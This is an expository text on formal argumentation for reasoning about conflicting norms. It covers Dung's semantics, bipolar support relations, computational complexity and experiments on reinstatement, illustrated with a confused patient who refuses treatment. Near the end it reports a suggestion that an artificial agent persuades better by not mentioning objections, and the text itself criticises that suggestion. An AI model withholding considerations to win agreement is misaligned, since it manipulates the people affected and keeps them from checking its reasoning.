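# Formal argumentation with attack and support for machine reasoning about conflicting norms

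## Arguments, norms and disagreement: the basic ideas

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a graph. The nodes are arguments, the links are attacks and supports, and exact rules determine which arguments a reasoner can accept together. The field grew out of attempts to model everyday reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from incomplete information and later retract some of them. Some researchers now want machines to use it on moral and legal questions about which reasonable people disagree, and to give reasons for their actions.

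### Norms and how they conflict

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under a condition. For example, a driver must stop if the light is red. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call such rules regulative and distinguish them from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what within an institution, such as cars counting as vehicles under traffic rules. A norm is neither true nor false, since a command describes nothing. But a statement about what a norm requires, such as "according to the house rules, John ought to leave the room", is either true or false. Deontic logic, which studies obligation and permission, works mostly with such statements.

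Norms conflict when a person has two or more obligations and cannot fulfil all of them. Sometimes the obligations contradict each other, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), where someone promises Jones a meeting and promises Smith that the meeting will not happen. More often, the obligations are logically compatible but circumstances prevent the person from fulfilling both. A parent cannot keep a lunch appointment while rushing a choking child to hospital. Conflicts also arise because norms come from different authorities and because general rules cover situations that their makers did not foresee. Such conflicts also arise for software. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Millière (2025) points out in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that these norms can conflict, for instance when a user asks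 for dangerous information.

Some conflicts have an obvious answer. Helping the child comes before keeping the lunch appointment, and philosophers following W. D. Ross describe keeping the appointment as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. Legal systems have general rules for resolving conflicts, such as that higher-ranking law takes precedence over lower, and later law over earlier. In other conflicts, people don't agree on which norm ranks higher, or the ranking depends on a disputed fact.

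A medical case in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) has both features. It is part of BENR, a dataset of 103 short reasoning problems, 47 of which follow patterns typical of bioethics. A patient who is severely confused because of a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the doctor must decide whether to treat. One principle requires respect for other people's autonomy, and another holds that promoting their wellbeing is good.

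### Where classical logic fails

Suppose a programmer instructs a machine both to treat and not to treat, and lets it reason in classical logic. If the programmer writes the instructions as plain facts, p and not-p, the machine can prove any sentence q. It can infer "p or q" from p, and then infer q from "p or q" and not-p.

Writing the instructions as obligations helps less than one might hope. Deontic logicians use O p for "it ought to be that p", and O p and O not-p do not contradict each other on their face, since a person can have two conflicting duties without both doing and not doing the same thing. But Standard Deontic Logic, the field's benchmark system, has an axiom that if p is obligatory then not-p is not, which rules out conflicts by assumption. Logicians can drop the axiom, but the explosion can then be derived in another way, as Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting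 Obligations* shows in a few lines. Applied to the patient, the derivation runs as follows.

1. The doctor ought to treat the patient.
2. So the doctor ought to treat the patient or shred the patient's file, because "treat or shred" follows from "treat".
3. The doctor ought not to treat the patient.
4. So the doctor ought to shred the file.

The same argument works for any other action in place of the shredding, so everything becomes obligatory. But both inferences look sound in ordinary cases. If drivers ought to stay under fifty miles per hour, they ought to stay under a hundred, and line 2 follows from line 1 in the same way. If the law obliges a man to fight or to perform public service, and his religion obliges him not to fight, he ought to perform the service. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 by the same reasoning.

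Nair proves that no deontic logic can keep these two patterns of inference and avoid the explosion, given two properties that any relation of logical consequence has. The first, cut, allows a conclusion already drawn to serve as a premise for the next. The second, monotonicity, means that a conclusion entailed by a set of premises is still entailed when further premises are added. Nair responds by distinguishing logical consequence from good reasoning, which need not have both properties.

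Deontic logicians have mostly tried to give up one of the inferences. Some of their systems no longer merge separate obligations into a joint one, some restrict the step from an obligation to what follows from it, and others change the meaning of negation so that a contradiction does not spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that these systems also block inferences unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the person with the two incompatible promises also ought to visit Tom and, on visiting him, ought to hand over a letter. In all these systems, the obligation to hand over the letter no longer follows, even though it has nothing to do with the promises. More recent "adaptive" logics suspend the inferences only for the obligations that are in conflict, so the obligation to hand over the letter still follows.

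Monotonicity is a problem even where no obligations clash. A doctor hears that the patient refuses and concludes that treatment is out of the question, then learns of the fever and withdraws the conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this withdrawal, because whatever follows from the refusal alone still follows from the refusal plus the fever. Logicians call reasoning like the doctor's defeasible. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, is the bird Tweety, who is presumed to fly until one learns that Tweety is a penguin.

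If the rule is rewritten to forbid treating a patient who refuses and is competent, the machine must prove competence before it can respect any refusal. The rule would also need other exceptions, since the patient may have misunderstood the diagnosis or been pressured by relatives, and it is hard to see where the list would stop. Non-monotonic logics instead let a conclusion stand until something defeats it. In 2013, Broersen and colleagues still considered it an open question whether tools of this kind suit obligations and permissions.

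### Arguments, attacks and supports

Formal argumentation leaves conflicting norms unchanged and represents the conflict as a relation between arguments. An argument is a reason offered for a claim. One argument attacks another if accepting the first counts against accepting the second, and supports it if accepting the first counts in favor of accepting the second.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced the version of formal argumentation on which most later work builds. The paper opens with a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A blames B's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising A's government. B replies that A's government does not recognise B's either. A answers that B's government is a terrorist government, which, if true, would justify withholding recognition. If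 the exchange stops there, A wins under the folk principle that whoever has the last word wins, which Dung aimed to express mathematically.

Dung's theory treats each argument as a node with no internal structure and considers only its relations to other arguments. An argumentation framework is a set of these nodes with an attack relation on it. This approach is called abstract argumentation. In structured argumentation, an argument has premises and a conclusion, so we can specify which part of it an attack targets.

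The patient's case makes a suitable example for both. Five arguments are enough:

- **a**: Treat, because the treatment saves the patient's life.
- **b**: Do not treat, because the patient refuses.
- **c**: The refusal does not count, because fever has left the patient confused.
- **d**: The thermometer shows a high temperature.
- **e**: The thermometer is faulty.

Arguments a, b and c come from the BENR example. The thermometer is an addition that introduces a support and a dispute about evidence.

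The graph has four attack arrows and one support link. Arguments a and b attack each other because their conclusions are incompatible. Argument c attacks b, but b does not attack c. Argument d supports c, and e attacks d.

The attacks differ in kind. Arguments a and b recommend opposite actions. Argument c recommends no action but challenges the inference from the refusal to the conclusion that the doctor should not treat, because a refusal made without mental competence does not express an autonomous decision. Farjami and colleagues explain that the reason not to treat is "undercut" and the reason to treat remains. Argument e, about the thermometer, similarly removes one reason to believe that the patient has a fever but leaves open whether the patient has one.

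Without d and e, the graph is the same as that of Dung's quarrel: two arguments attack each other, and a third, which nothing attacks, attacks one of them. A theory that uses only the arrows must therefore produce the same result for a diplomatic insult and a hospital refusal. This generality is the strength of the abstract approach, since one definition serves every subject, but it is also why many researchers have wanted to add to it.

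Dung's framework has only attacks, and support was an early addition. Attacks alone cannot represent the link from d to c, so discovering that the thermometer is faulty cannot affect c. Whether it should affect c depends on whether there are other grounds for thinking that the patient is confused. A nurse who has talked to the patient has such grounds, but a doctor who has seen only the temperature chart does not. "Support" covers both situations, so it has several rival formal definitions.

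### Three things called pluralism

Nothing so far settles how much weight a competent patient's refusal should carry. To address this, researchers turn to pluralism, a word with three uses.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts it with monism, the view that there is only one. A monist who takes wellbeing to be the only basic value can still say that doctors should heed refusals, because people generally live better when doctors do. Arguments a and b are then both about how much wellbeing results, while for a pluralist they rest on different values, wellbeing and autonomy. One argument for pluralism is that a doctor who makes the right choice may reasonably regret what the other option would have preserved, which is hard to explain if the doctor merely chose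 more of a single good over less of it. Pluralists have to explain how anyone can compare values that have no common measure. Value pluralism does not imply relativism, because it does not treat all systems of values as equally true.

Reasonable disagreement occurs between people who reason carefully and in good faith. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that such people will still arrive at different moral and religious outlooks under free institutions, partly because they weigh the same considerations differently. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) takes from the philosopher Charles Larmore the related idea that moral disagreement can persist among people who have the facts right, since they may rank legitimate considerations differently. Two doctors can agree that a and b both state good reasons but disagree about which is stronger. One can accept that reasonable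 disagreement exists without accepting value pluralism, because a case for tolerating different outlooks need not assume that there are many basic values.

Yaacov observes that some writers treat moral disagreement as uncertainty about which single theory is correct. A machine built on that view would look for the most likely theory or average over several. Yaacov instead holds that morality itself is plural, and gives the example of a care robot whose patient has a severe cognitive impairment and physically resists essential treatment. Concern for consequences favours immediate sedation, respect for autonomy weighs against it, and virtue ethics opposes harsh restraint. Yaacov's preferred response, minimal sedation with gentle guidance and reassurance, draws on all three. The thought experiment illustrates what a system would lose by selecting one theory before it starts to reason, though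 it is not evidence that a robot could find such a response.

In philosophy, logical pluralism is the thesis that more than one logic is correct. In formal argumentation, it means using different logics for different arguments within one system. For example, argument b needs a notion of obligation, but argument d, which is about a measurement, does not. The closest existing work is by Farjami and colleagues, who treat the logic as an adjustable part of their system. Their example is the step from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it". The modal logic KD has this step built in, but in ordinary first-order logic a programmer has to add it as an axiom. Their system applies one logic at a time to a whole problem, so it does not mix logics within a single dispute.

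### Two meanings of "higher-order"

The term "higher-order" is also ambiguous, and it causes more confusion because both of its meanings occur in the same papers. In logic, it describes what a sentence can generalise about. First-order logic generalises about individuals, as in "every patient has a temperature". Higher-order logic (HOL) also generalises about properties, sets and relations, as in a statement about every set of arguments that contains no internal attack. HOL is expressive enough to represent other logics too. For example, an embedding translates a logic of obligation into HOL so that it can be used with existing theorem provers and with model finders, which are programs that search for an example or a counterexample to a formula.

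In argumentation theory, a "higher-order" framework is one in which attacks and supports can themselves be attacked or supported. For example, a hospital rule may let doctors give life-saving treatment in an emergency even if the patient has refused it. The rule attacks the refusal's attack on the argument for treatment, but leaves intact the claims that the patient refused and that the refusal is a reason. "Recursive framework" is a clearer name, because it reserves "higher-order" for higher-order logic (HOL). The two ideas are independent, since one can encode Dung's plain frameworks in HOL and define recursive frameworks without it.

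### A short chronology

Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951 made deontic logic a full branch of symbolic logic. Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995 and showed that many existing systems for defeasible reasoning were special cases of his theory. In 2005 Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added a support relation and called the result a bipolar framework. Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues published embeddings of deontic logics in higher-order logic in 2018 and 2019, followed in 2020 by LogiKEy, a general method for building and testing such embeddings. Farjami and colleagues connected LogiKEy to language models in 2026.

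## Attack, defence and which arguments can stand together

Once a dispute is represented as a graph, a reasoner has to decide which arguments to accept. Dung starts from the idea that a rational person accepts an argument only if they can answer every attack on it. In the patient's case, for example, the argument for treating (a) and the argument from the refusal (b) attack each other, and the argument from the patient's confusion (c) attacks b. The two arguments about the thermometer come later, once support is defined.

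### Defence and admissible sets

In symbols, a framework is a pair (Args, Att), where Args is the set of arguments and Att contains the pair (x, y) if x attacks y. For the patient, Args is {a, b, c} and Att is {(a, b), (b, a), (c, b)}. A set of arguments attacks y if at least one of its members does. Three definitions follow for any set S:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
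- S defends an argument x if S attacks every argument that attacks x.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

In the patient's case, the conflict-free sets are the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. All except {b} are admissible. The set {b} fails because c attacks b and b does not attack c. The set {a} is admissible because a counterattacks b, its only attacker. An argument can therefore defend itself just by counterattacking, which matters when two principles clash and nothing else bears on the question.

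If an admissible set S defends an argument x, then adding x to S gives another admissible set. Suppose instead that x conflicts with some member of S. If x attacks that member, S attacks x in return, because S defends its members, so in either case some member of S attacks x. But S defends x, so S also attacks that member, which contradicts S being conflict-free. The same reasoning rules out an x that attacks itself. A reasoner can therefore build up a position one defended argument at a time without having to drop earlier ones.

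### Grounded, complete, preferred and stable extensions

Dung's characteristic function F takes a set of arguments S and returns all the arguments that S defends. To find the most cautious position, start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

1. F(∅) = {c}. Nothing attacks c, while a and b each have an attacker that the empty set cannot answer.
2. F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b.
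3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. The process has stopped.

The result, {a, c}, is the grounded extension. It is the least fixed point of F, where a fixed point is a set that F returns unchanged. Dung obtains the same sequence for the quarrel between the two countries. In both cases the last argument removes an objection and restores the argument that the objection had defeated, which logicians call reinstatement.

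A least fixed point always exists because F is monotonic, meaning that a larger set defends at least as much as a smaller one. The reasoning as a whole is still non-monotonic. If b is the only argument in the framework, a doctor accepts it. Adding c changes the grounded extension to {c}, so the doctor withdraws b, which classical logic does not allow.

The grounded extension is one of four kinds that Dung defines:

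- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

In the patient's case, {a, c} satisfies all four definitions, and no other set satisfies any of them. The set {a}, for example, is admissible but not complete, because it leaves out c, which every set defends because nothing attacks it.

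If we remove c, so that the patient is competent and still refuses, a and b attack only each other. The empty set defends neither, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {a} and {b} each defend themselves against the other, and both are preferred and stable extensions. The complete extensions are these two and the empty set. The Nixon diamond, a standard puzzle in the field, has the same structure. Richard Nixon is presumably a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and presumably not because he is a Republican.

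Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and every complete extension contains the grounded one. Dung also proves that if a framework has no infinite chain of arguments, each attacked by the next, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite framework has such a chain only if its attacks form a cycle. The choice of semantics therefore matters only in disputes that contain cycles, and a simple example is two principles of equal standing that attack each other.

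Every framework has a preferred extension, but some have no stable one. Dung illustrates this with a version of the stable marriage problem. A man and a woman love each other, while three other people form a triangle in which each loves the next. No arrangement of the triangle is stable, because someone always has a reason to leave. The only preferred extension contains just the happy couple. Many researchers at the time took the lack of a stable extension as a sign that the knowledge base was faulty. Dung replied that the description of the five people is correct and the problem lies in their situation.

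### In, Out and Undecided

An extension lists the accepted arguments but treats all the others alike, whereas a labelling marks each argument In, Out or Undecided. An argument is In if all its attackers are Out, Out if at least one attacker is In, and otherwise Undecided. The labellings that obey these rules correspond one to one to the complete extensions. Grounded semantics selects the labelling with the fewest arguments In, preferred semantics selects those with as many In as possible, and stable semantics allows no argument to be Undecided. *A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2021) gives computer-checked proofs of such correspondences between labellings and extensions.

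| Case | a | b | c | Semantics that select this labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused patient | In | Out | In | grounded, preferred, stable |
| Competent patient | Undecided | Undecided | – | grounded |
| Competent patient | In | Out | – | preferred, stable |
| Competent patient | Out | In | – | preferred, stable |

The difference between Out and Undecided affects what a doctor can tell a patient's family. If b is Out, the doctor can give them an answer to the refusal, but if b is Undecided, the doctor has only a competing consideration.

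### Acting on several extensions

A machine treats the confused patient under any of the four semantics. With the competent patient, a machine using grounded semantics accepts neither a nor b. Accepting neither is different from accepting that it should not treat, but the patient goes untreated either way. The framework does not contain a fallback, so the designer has to add one, such as referring the case to an ethics committee.

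A machine that follows preferred semantics has two coherent positions and needs a policy for using them. Horty (2002) compares the options in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*. The machine could pick one extension arbitrarily, much as people often do, but two copies of it might then treat one patient and leave an identical patient untreated. It could instead accept every argument that belongs to at least one extension, which logicians call credulous acceptance. It would then accept both a and b, and so an argument for treating and an argument against it, although no extension contains both. Horty also considers reading the result more weakly, as a list of what there is good reason to believe. That would suit a machine that has to report the considerations on each side, but it would not give the machine a decision.

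The remaining policy, sceptical acceptance, is to accept only arguments that belong to every extension. In the case of the competent patient, this means accepting no arguments, the same result as under grounded semantics.

### When every position approves the same act

Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can go further than the grounded extension. Suppose a dying patient is in pain and a machine has four arguments:

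- p: Give morphine, because the patient is in pain.
- q: Pain is not a sufficient reason to give morphine, because the family has not agreed.
- r: The family's agreement is unnecessary, because only the patient's wellbeing counts.
- s: The family's agreement is unnecessary, because only the patient's own wishes count.

Argument q attacks p. Arguments r and s both attack q, and they attack each other because each is based on a different consideration being the only one that counts. Every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {p, r} and {p, s}. Both contain p and exclude q, so the machine gives morphine whether it accepts r or s. A machine using grounded semantics would withhold morphine or call the committee because of a disagreement that doesn't affect whether to give it.

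Preferred semantics seems clearly better here, but Horty gives an example in which similar reasoning looks reckless. Your parents are dying, and each has half a million dollars. Your brother, who is extremely reliable, writes that your father will leave everything to him but your mother will leave everything to you. Your sister, equally reliable, writes that your mother will leave everything to her but your father will leave everything to you. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, and you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million. The letters contradict each other, so there are two extensions, and you inherit the money in both. Horty would not pay the deposit, because one sibling must be wrong and both may be, in which case you would inherit nothing.

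If only your brother had written, you could reasonably have believed him. Horty asks whether your sister's letter should lower your confidence. If it should, a conclusion that rests on conflicting arguments is less secure than one that rests on the same argument in every extension. Accepting what all extensions agree on resembles a valid inference in classical logic: if B or C is true, and A follows from each, then A is true. For extensions, the premise corresponding to "B or C is true" is that one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no reason why a sceptic should always grant this.

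Horty objects to floating conclusions, which are statements that different arguments support in different extensions. He would allow a machine to accept an argument that itself belongs to every extension. The morphine argument, p, passes this test because it is in both {p, r} and {p, s}. But r defends p in one extension and s defends it in the other, so it is still unclear whether one of the two principles must be right.

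Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that Horty's examples contain unstated information. When two witnesses contradict each other, the contradiction is a reason to distrust both. If a programmer adds this reason as a further argument, it attacks both testimonies, and the floating conclusion disappears without any change to the semantics. Prakken also describes cases where the conclusion should stand, such as when two interpretations of a legal norm conflict but both imply that someone has committed a tort. The judge then has no need to choose between them. The morphine case resembles the tort case because r and s are principles, and a conflict between principles does not show that anyone has misreported a fact.

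Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, test several explanations on ten examples and propose accepting floating conclusions by default, but rejecting them in two cases. In the first, the conflict discredits the sources, as with the siblings. In the second, a compromise is plausible and the conclusion does not follow from it. For example, if Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow, the cup may well be orange, so we should not conclude that it has a primary colour. We can still conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue. They sorted the examples by informally asking people, mostly academics, so the agreement they report is only suggestive.

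On this account, the morphine decision depends on whether there is a reasonable position between r and s that gives the family a say. If there is, the two extensions do not exhaust the options, and the machine should not treat their agreement as decisive. The graph cannot show whether such a position exists, because it contains only the arguments that someone has put into it. The law can stipulate an answer to this kind of question. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom the police catch with stolen jewellery. He must have either stolen it or bought it knowing it was stolen. German courts can convict him of the lesser offence, while Dutch courts must acquit unless the evidence shows which of the two he committed.

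However, more scepticism can lead a reasoner to accept a conclusion it should leave open. Prakken considers a reasoner who discards two arguments as soon as they conflict. Suppose Dixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he is not. He also lives in Chicago, where people usually own guns. Pacifists usually do not, and the rule about pacifists is stronger. The reasoner discards the argument that Dixon is a pacifist, so nothing is left to oppose the conclusion that he owns a gun. Grounded semantics avoids this mistake because it labels the argument for pacifism Undecided, and an Undecided attacker is enough to keep its target from being In.

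### Complexity and solvers

One can find the extensions by hand for three or four arguments. But fifty arguments have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so computer scientists have studied how the effort grows with the size of the graph. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a given argument belongs to at least one extension or to all of them.

| Semantics | In some extension | In every extension |
|---|---|---|
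| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

The grounded extension is easy to compute because each application of F either adds an argument or ends the process, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of arguments. The same calculation gives the sceptically accepted arguments under complete semantics, since the arguments that belong to every complete extension are exactly those in the grounded extension.

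To show that an argument belongs to some preferred extension, one need only find an admissible set that contains it. This problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that a proposed set can be checked quickly, but all known methods of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still. A counterexample is a preferred extension that lacks the argument, and even checking a proposed one is hard, because it requires showing that no larger admissible set contains it. Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP and coNP.

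Most leading solvers translate the graph into propositional logic and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula. Each argument becomes a variable that is true if the argument is accepted. For every attack of x on y, the formula rules out accepting both, and also rules out accepting y without accepting some attacker of x. The satisfying assignments correspond exactly to the admissible sets. To test sceptical acceptance of an argument, the solver finds an admissible set without it and enlarges the set as far as possible. If the enlarged set still lacks the argument, it is a counterexample. If the set now contains the argument, the solver excludes that region of the search and tries again.

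Since 2015, the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation has compared programs that work out which arguments can stand together. The best can often handle graphs with thousands of arguments, but they fail on some much smaller graphs with many overlapping cycles. Most hand-drawn graphs of moral and legal disputes have far fewer than thousands of arguments, so computing time matters less for them than whether they have the right arrows.

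### Do people reason this way?

Dung presented the theory as an account of human argument, and a machine that gives reasons to people has to use standards they recognise. Reinstatement is the obvious thing to test because all four semantics depend on it and some theorists doubt it. Prakken reports an objection by Horty that uses Microsoft as an example. Employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. The rule about department X defeats the rule about new employees, but this should not restore the conclusion that a new employee there is a millionaire.

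Prakken agrees about Microsoft but gives a sentencing example in which reinstatement is correct. Theft allows up to six years in prison, theft out of poverty allows no more than three, and theft during a riot requires more than four. If the riot rule outranks the poverty rule, a poor person who steals during a riot should get between four and six years, so the general limit of six is reinstated. Prakken thinks a programmer should keep reinstatement and add explicit exceptions where a special rule permanently cancels a general one.

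Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether defending an attacked argument restores people's confidence in it. They recruited twenty people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one of the six sets of arguments, the original argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The attacking argument is that the battery is working because it was new that day, and the defending argument is that nobody can have changed it because the garage was closed. Participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence, so the defence restored some but not all of the lost confidence. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection,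 even a refuted one, leads people to think of others.

A second experiment, with 47 people, compared a single defender with two defenders that attacked each other, as r and s do in the morphine case. The ratings recovered about equally in both groups, which supports preferred over grounded semantics. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

The materials are also a problem. In a pilot for *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018), 27 students and 14 experts in argumentation judged the direction of the attacks in these examples. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts saw the intended one-way attacks as one-way. Most saw the two arguments as attacking each other. If all the attacks in the battery example run both ways, there are two preferred extensions, one with the original argument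 and its defender and one with the attacker alone. The original argument is then not sceptically accepted even in theory, so its recovery could be incomplete because participants understood a different graph, not because they reasoned differently.

For the main study, Cramer and Guillaume wrote new arguments and tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Each student judged every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the answers in a group of three to five, and then judged again. One set concerned an old encyclopaedia's claim that amylase is an enzyme. A later article denied it, and two more recent laboratory studies corrected the article but disagreed about whether the enzyme is biologically active. On the arguments where the semantics differ, preferred semantics predicted all the answers in the scientific examples, 97.5% in the mathematical ones and 67.5% in the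 news reports. Grounded semantics predicted 0%, 2.5% and 27.5% respectively. In the amylase example, the two studies that defend the encyclopaedia's claim disagree on a side issue and neither discredits the other, so the result does not show that people would also pay the deposit in the yacht example.

Preferred semantics lost its advantage in larger graphs. In *Technical report of “Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks”* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), 61 students judged twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments. The arguments concerned buried treasure on an imaginary island whose inhabitants called one another untrustworthy. Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of the answers, preferred semantics 68.4%, and CF2, a newer proposal, 75.5%. CF2 takes each cluster of arguments linked by cycles and chooses a largest conflict-free set from it, without requiring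 the set to defend itself. When three arguments attack one another in a cycle, CF2 accepts any one of them, whereas preferred semantics accepts none.

These averages combine two groups. Of the 49 students who answered coherently, 22 marked an argument undecided whenever there was some reason for doubt. This simple strategy closely matched the predictions of grounded semantics, under which 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided. The other 27 students' answers matched CF2 best, at 79.8%, while preferred and grounded semantics were both near 73%. Cramer and Guillaume think more people used the simple strategy than in their earlier experiment because this task was harder.

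The partial recovery that Rahwan and colleagues found seems to be real. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the test online with 130 volunteers, 103 of whom gave complete answers. Ratings averaged 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after it had been attacked and defended. Showing a further group all the arguments at once made little difference. Some theorists have cited the original result in support of semantics that grade arguments by degree and rank an unattacked argument above a successfully defended one. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues consider this premature, partly because of doubts about how participants read the examples, and partly because a theory of how people should argue need not match how they actually argue.

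Rahwan and colleagues infer from their data that an artificial agent may persuade people better by not mentioning an objection, even one it can answer. On this approach, a machine that recommends treating the confused patient would not mention the refusal. It might win more agreement, but the family could not check its reasoning. The experiments are more useful for deciding how to present a result than for choosing a semantics. People generally accept that answering an objection helps an argument, so a machine can expect them to follow such a defence. But they disagree about when to suspend judgement, and almost none of the test materials concerned norms, so the data do not show which semantics to use for moral disputes. A designer has to choose by weighing the harm of a wrong act against the harm of a delay.

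## Support and its competing definitions

The patient's case now includes the two thermometer arguments. The high reading (d) supports the argument from confusion (c), and the claim that the thermometer is faulty (e) attacks d. Dung's framework cannot represent the support from d to c.

*On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2005) added support as a second relation between arguments. A bipolar framework is a triple (Args, Att, Sup), where Sup contains the pair (x, y) if x supports y. For the patient, Att is {(a, b), (b, a), (c, b), (e, d)} and Sup is {(d, c)}. The definition leaves the meaning of support open. In the early work, support matters mainly because it combines with existing attacks to produce new ones. If x supports z and z attacks y, then x has a supported attack on y. If x attacks z and z supports y, then x has a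 secondary attack on y. In both cases, the support can pass through several arguments. After adding the new attacks to the graph, a reasoner can delete the support links and apply any of Dung's semantics.

Two examples in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2013) show that a secondary attack is right in some cases and wrong in others. In the first, a lamp lights only if the electric meter works, so a failure in the meter is a reason to think that the lamp will stay dark. In the second, an honours degree supports the claim that a student will get a scholarship, and one bad mark rules out honours. But if a modest income also qualifies a student, the bad mark alone does not show that the student will miss the scholarship. Both graphs have an attack followed by a support, and only the meaning of the support differs.

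### Deductive, necessary and evidential support

Researchers therefore defined narrower kinds of support. The deductive reading of "x supports y" is that anyone who accepts x must accept y. The necessary reading is that one can accept y only if one accepts x. Each reading justifies two kinds of derived attack.

| Pattern in the graph | Derived attack | Reading that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| x supports z, and z attacks y | supported attack from x to y | deductive |
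| y supports z, and x attacks z | mediated attack from x to y | deductive |
| x attacks z, and z supports y | secondary attack from x to y | necessary |
| z supports x, and z attacks y | extended attack from x to y | necessary |

The mediated attack is the deductive reading of support applied in reverse. If accepting y commits one to accepting z, then a reason to reject z is also a reason to reject y. The extended attack is similar but relies on necessary support. If accepting x requires accepting z, and z attacks y, then x and y cannot both be accepted.

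If x is enough for y, then y is necessary for x, so a deductive support from x to y is equivalent to a necessary support from y to x. Reversing the support arrows turns supported attacks into extended ones and mediated attacks into secondary ones. *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2020) uses "supported" and "mediated" for attacks under both readings, so the same word can refer to different patterns in different papers.

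In the patient example, the deductive reading adds one attack, from d to b, because d supports c and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c or e, so the characteristic function first returns {c, e}. In the next round c defends a against b, and the grounded extension is {a, c, e}. The doctor has a justification for treatment even though the thermometer is faulty.

The necessary reading instead adds an attack from e to c, because e attacks d and c depends on d. Now only e has no attacker. It removes both d and c, which leaves a and b attacking each other with nothing to decide between them, so the doctor again has a competent patient who refuses. The grounded extension is {e}, and the preferred extensions are {a, e} and {b, e}.

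In an example by Alfano and colleagues, changing the reading of support reverses the decision about whether to play tennis. It is windy, and wind attacks the claim that it is raining. Rain supports the claim that the court is wet, and a wet court attacks playing tennis. On the necessary reading, the only complete extension contains wind and playing tennis. On the deductive reading, it contains wind and the wet court, which rules out tennis. The support comes from the rule that if it is raining, the court is wet. This rule makes rain a sufficient condition, which suggests the deductive reading. But nobody has given any reason to think that the court is wet. That claim is accepted only because Dung's semantics accept every argument that nothing attacks. The same default keeps c accepted when the thermometer fails.

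The deductive reading has another drawback when support represents evidence. Suppose argument g, that the patient passes a test of mental capacity, attacks c. Since d supports c, the deductive reading adds a mediated attack from g to d, and the doctor must conclude from the patient's clear answers that the thermometer does not show a high temperature. This attack is unreasonable because a high temperature does not guarantee confusion. Such an attack is reasonable in the scholarship example, where very good marks in every test guarantee honours, so a bad mark that rules out honours also rules out very good marks in every test.

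In evidential support, which Nir Oren and Timothy Norman introduced in 2008, prima facie arguments can stand without support, and every other argument needs a chain of support that starts from prima facie arguments. *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Polberg, 2014) presents the formal version using a special argument η, which represents the available evidence and cannot be attacked. An argument *A* has evidential support from a set *S* if *A* is η, or if some members of *S* jointly support *A* and each of them has evidential support from *S* without relying on *A*.

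This definition changes which attacks count and how a set can answer them, without adding new attacks. A set need not defend against an attacker that lacks a chain of support. It can answer a supported attacker by attacking either the attacker itself or an argument on which the attacker's support depends. Suppose a, b, d and e are prima facie, while c needs support. The attack from e on d breaks the only chain of support for c, so c cannot be accepted and the grounded extension, leaving out η, is again {e}.

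### Adding a second supporter

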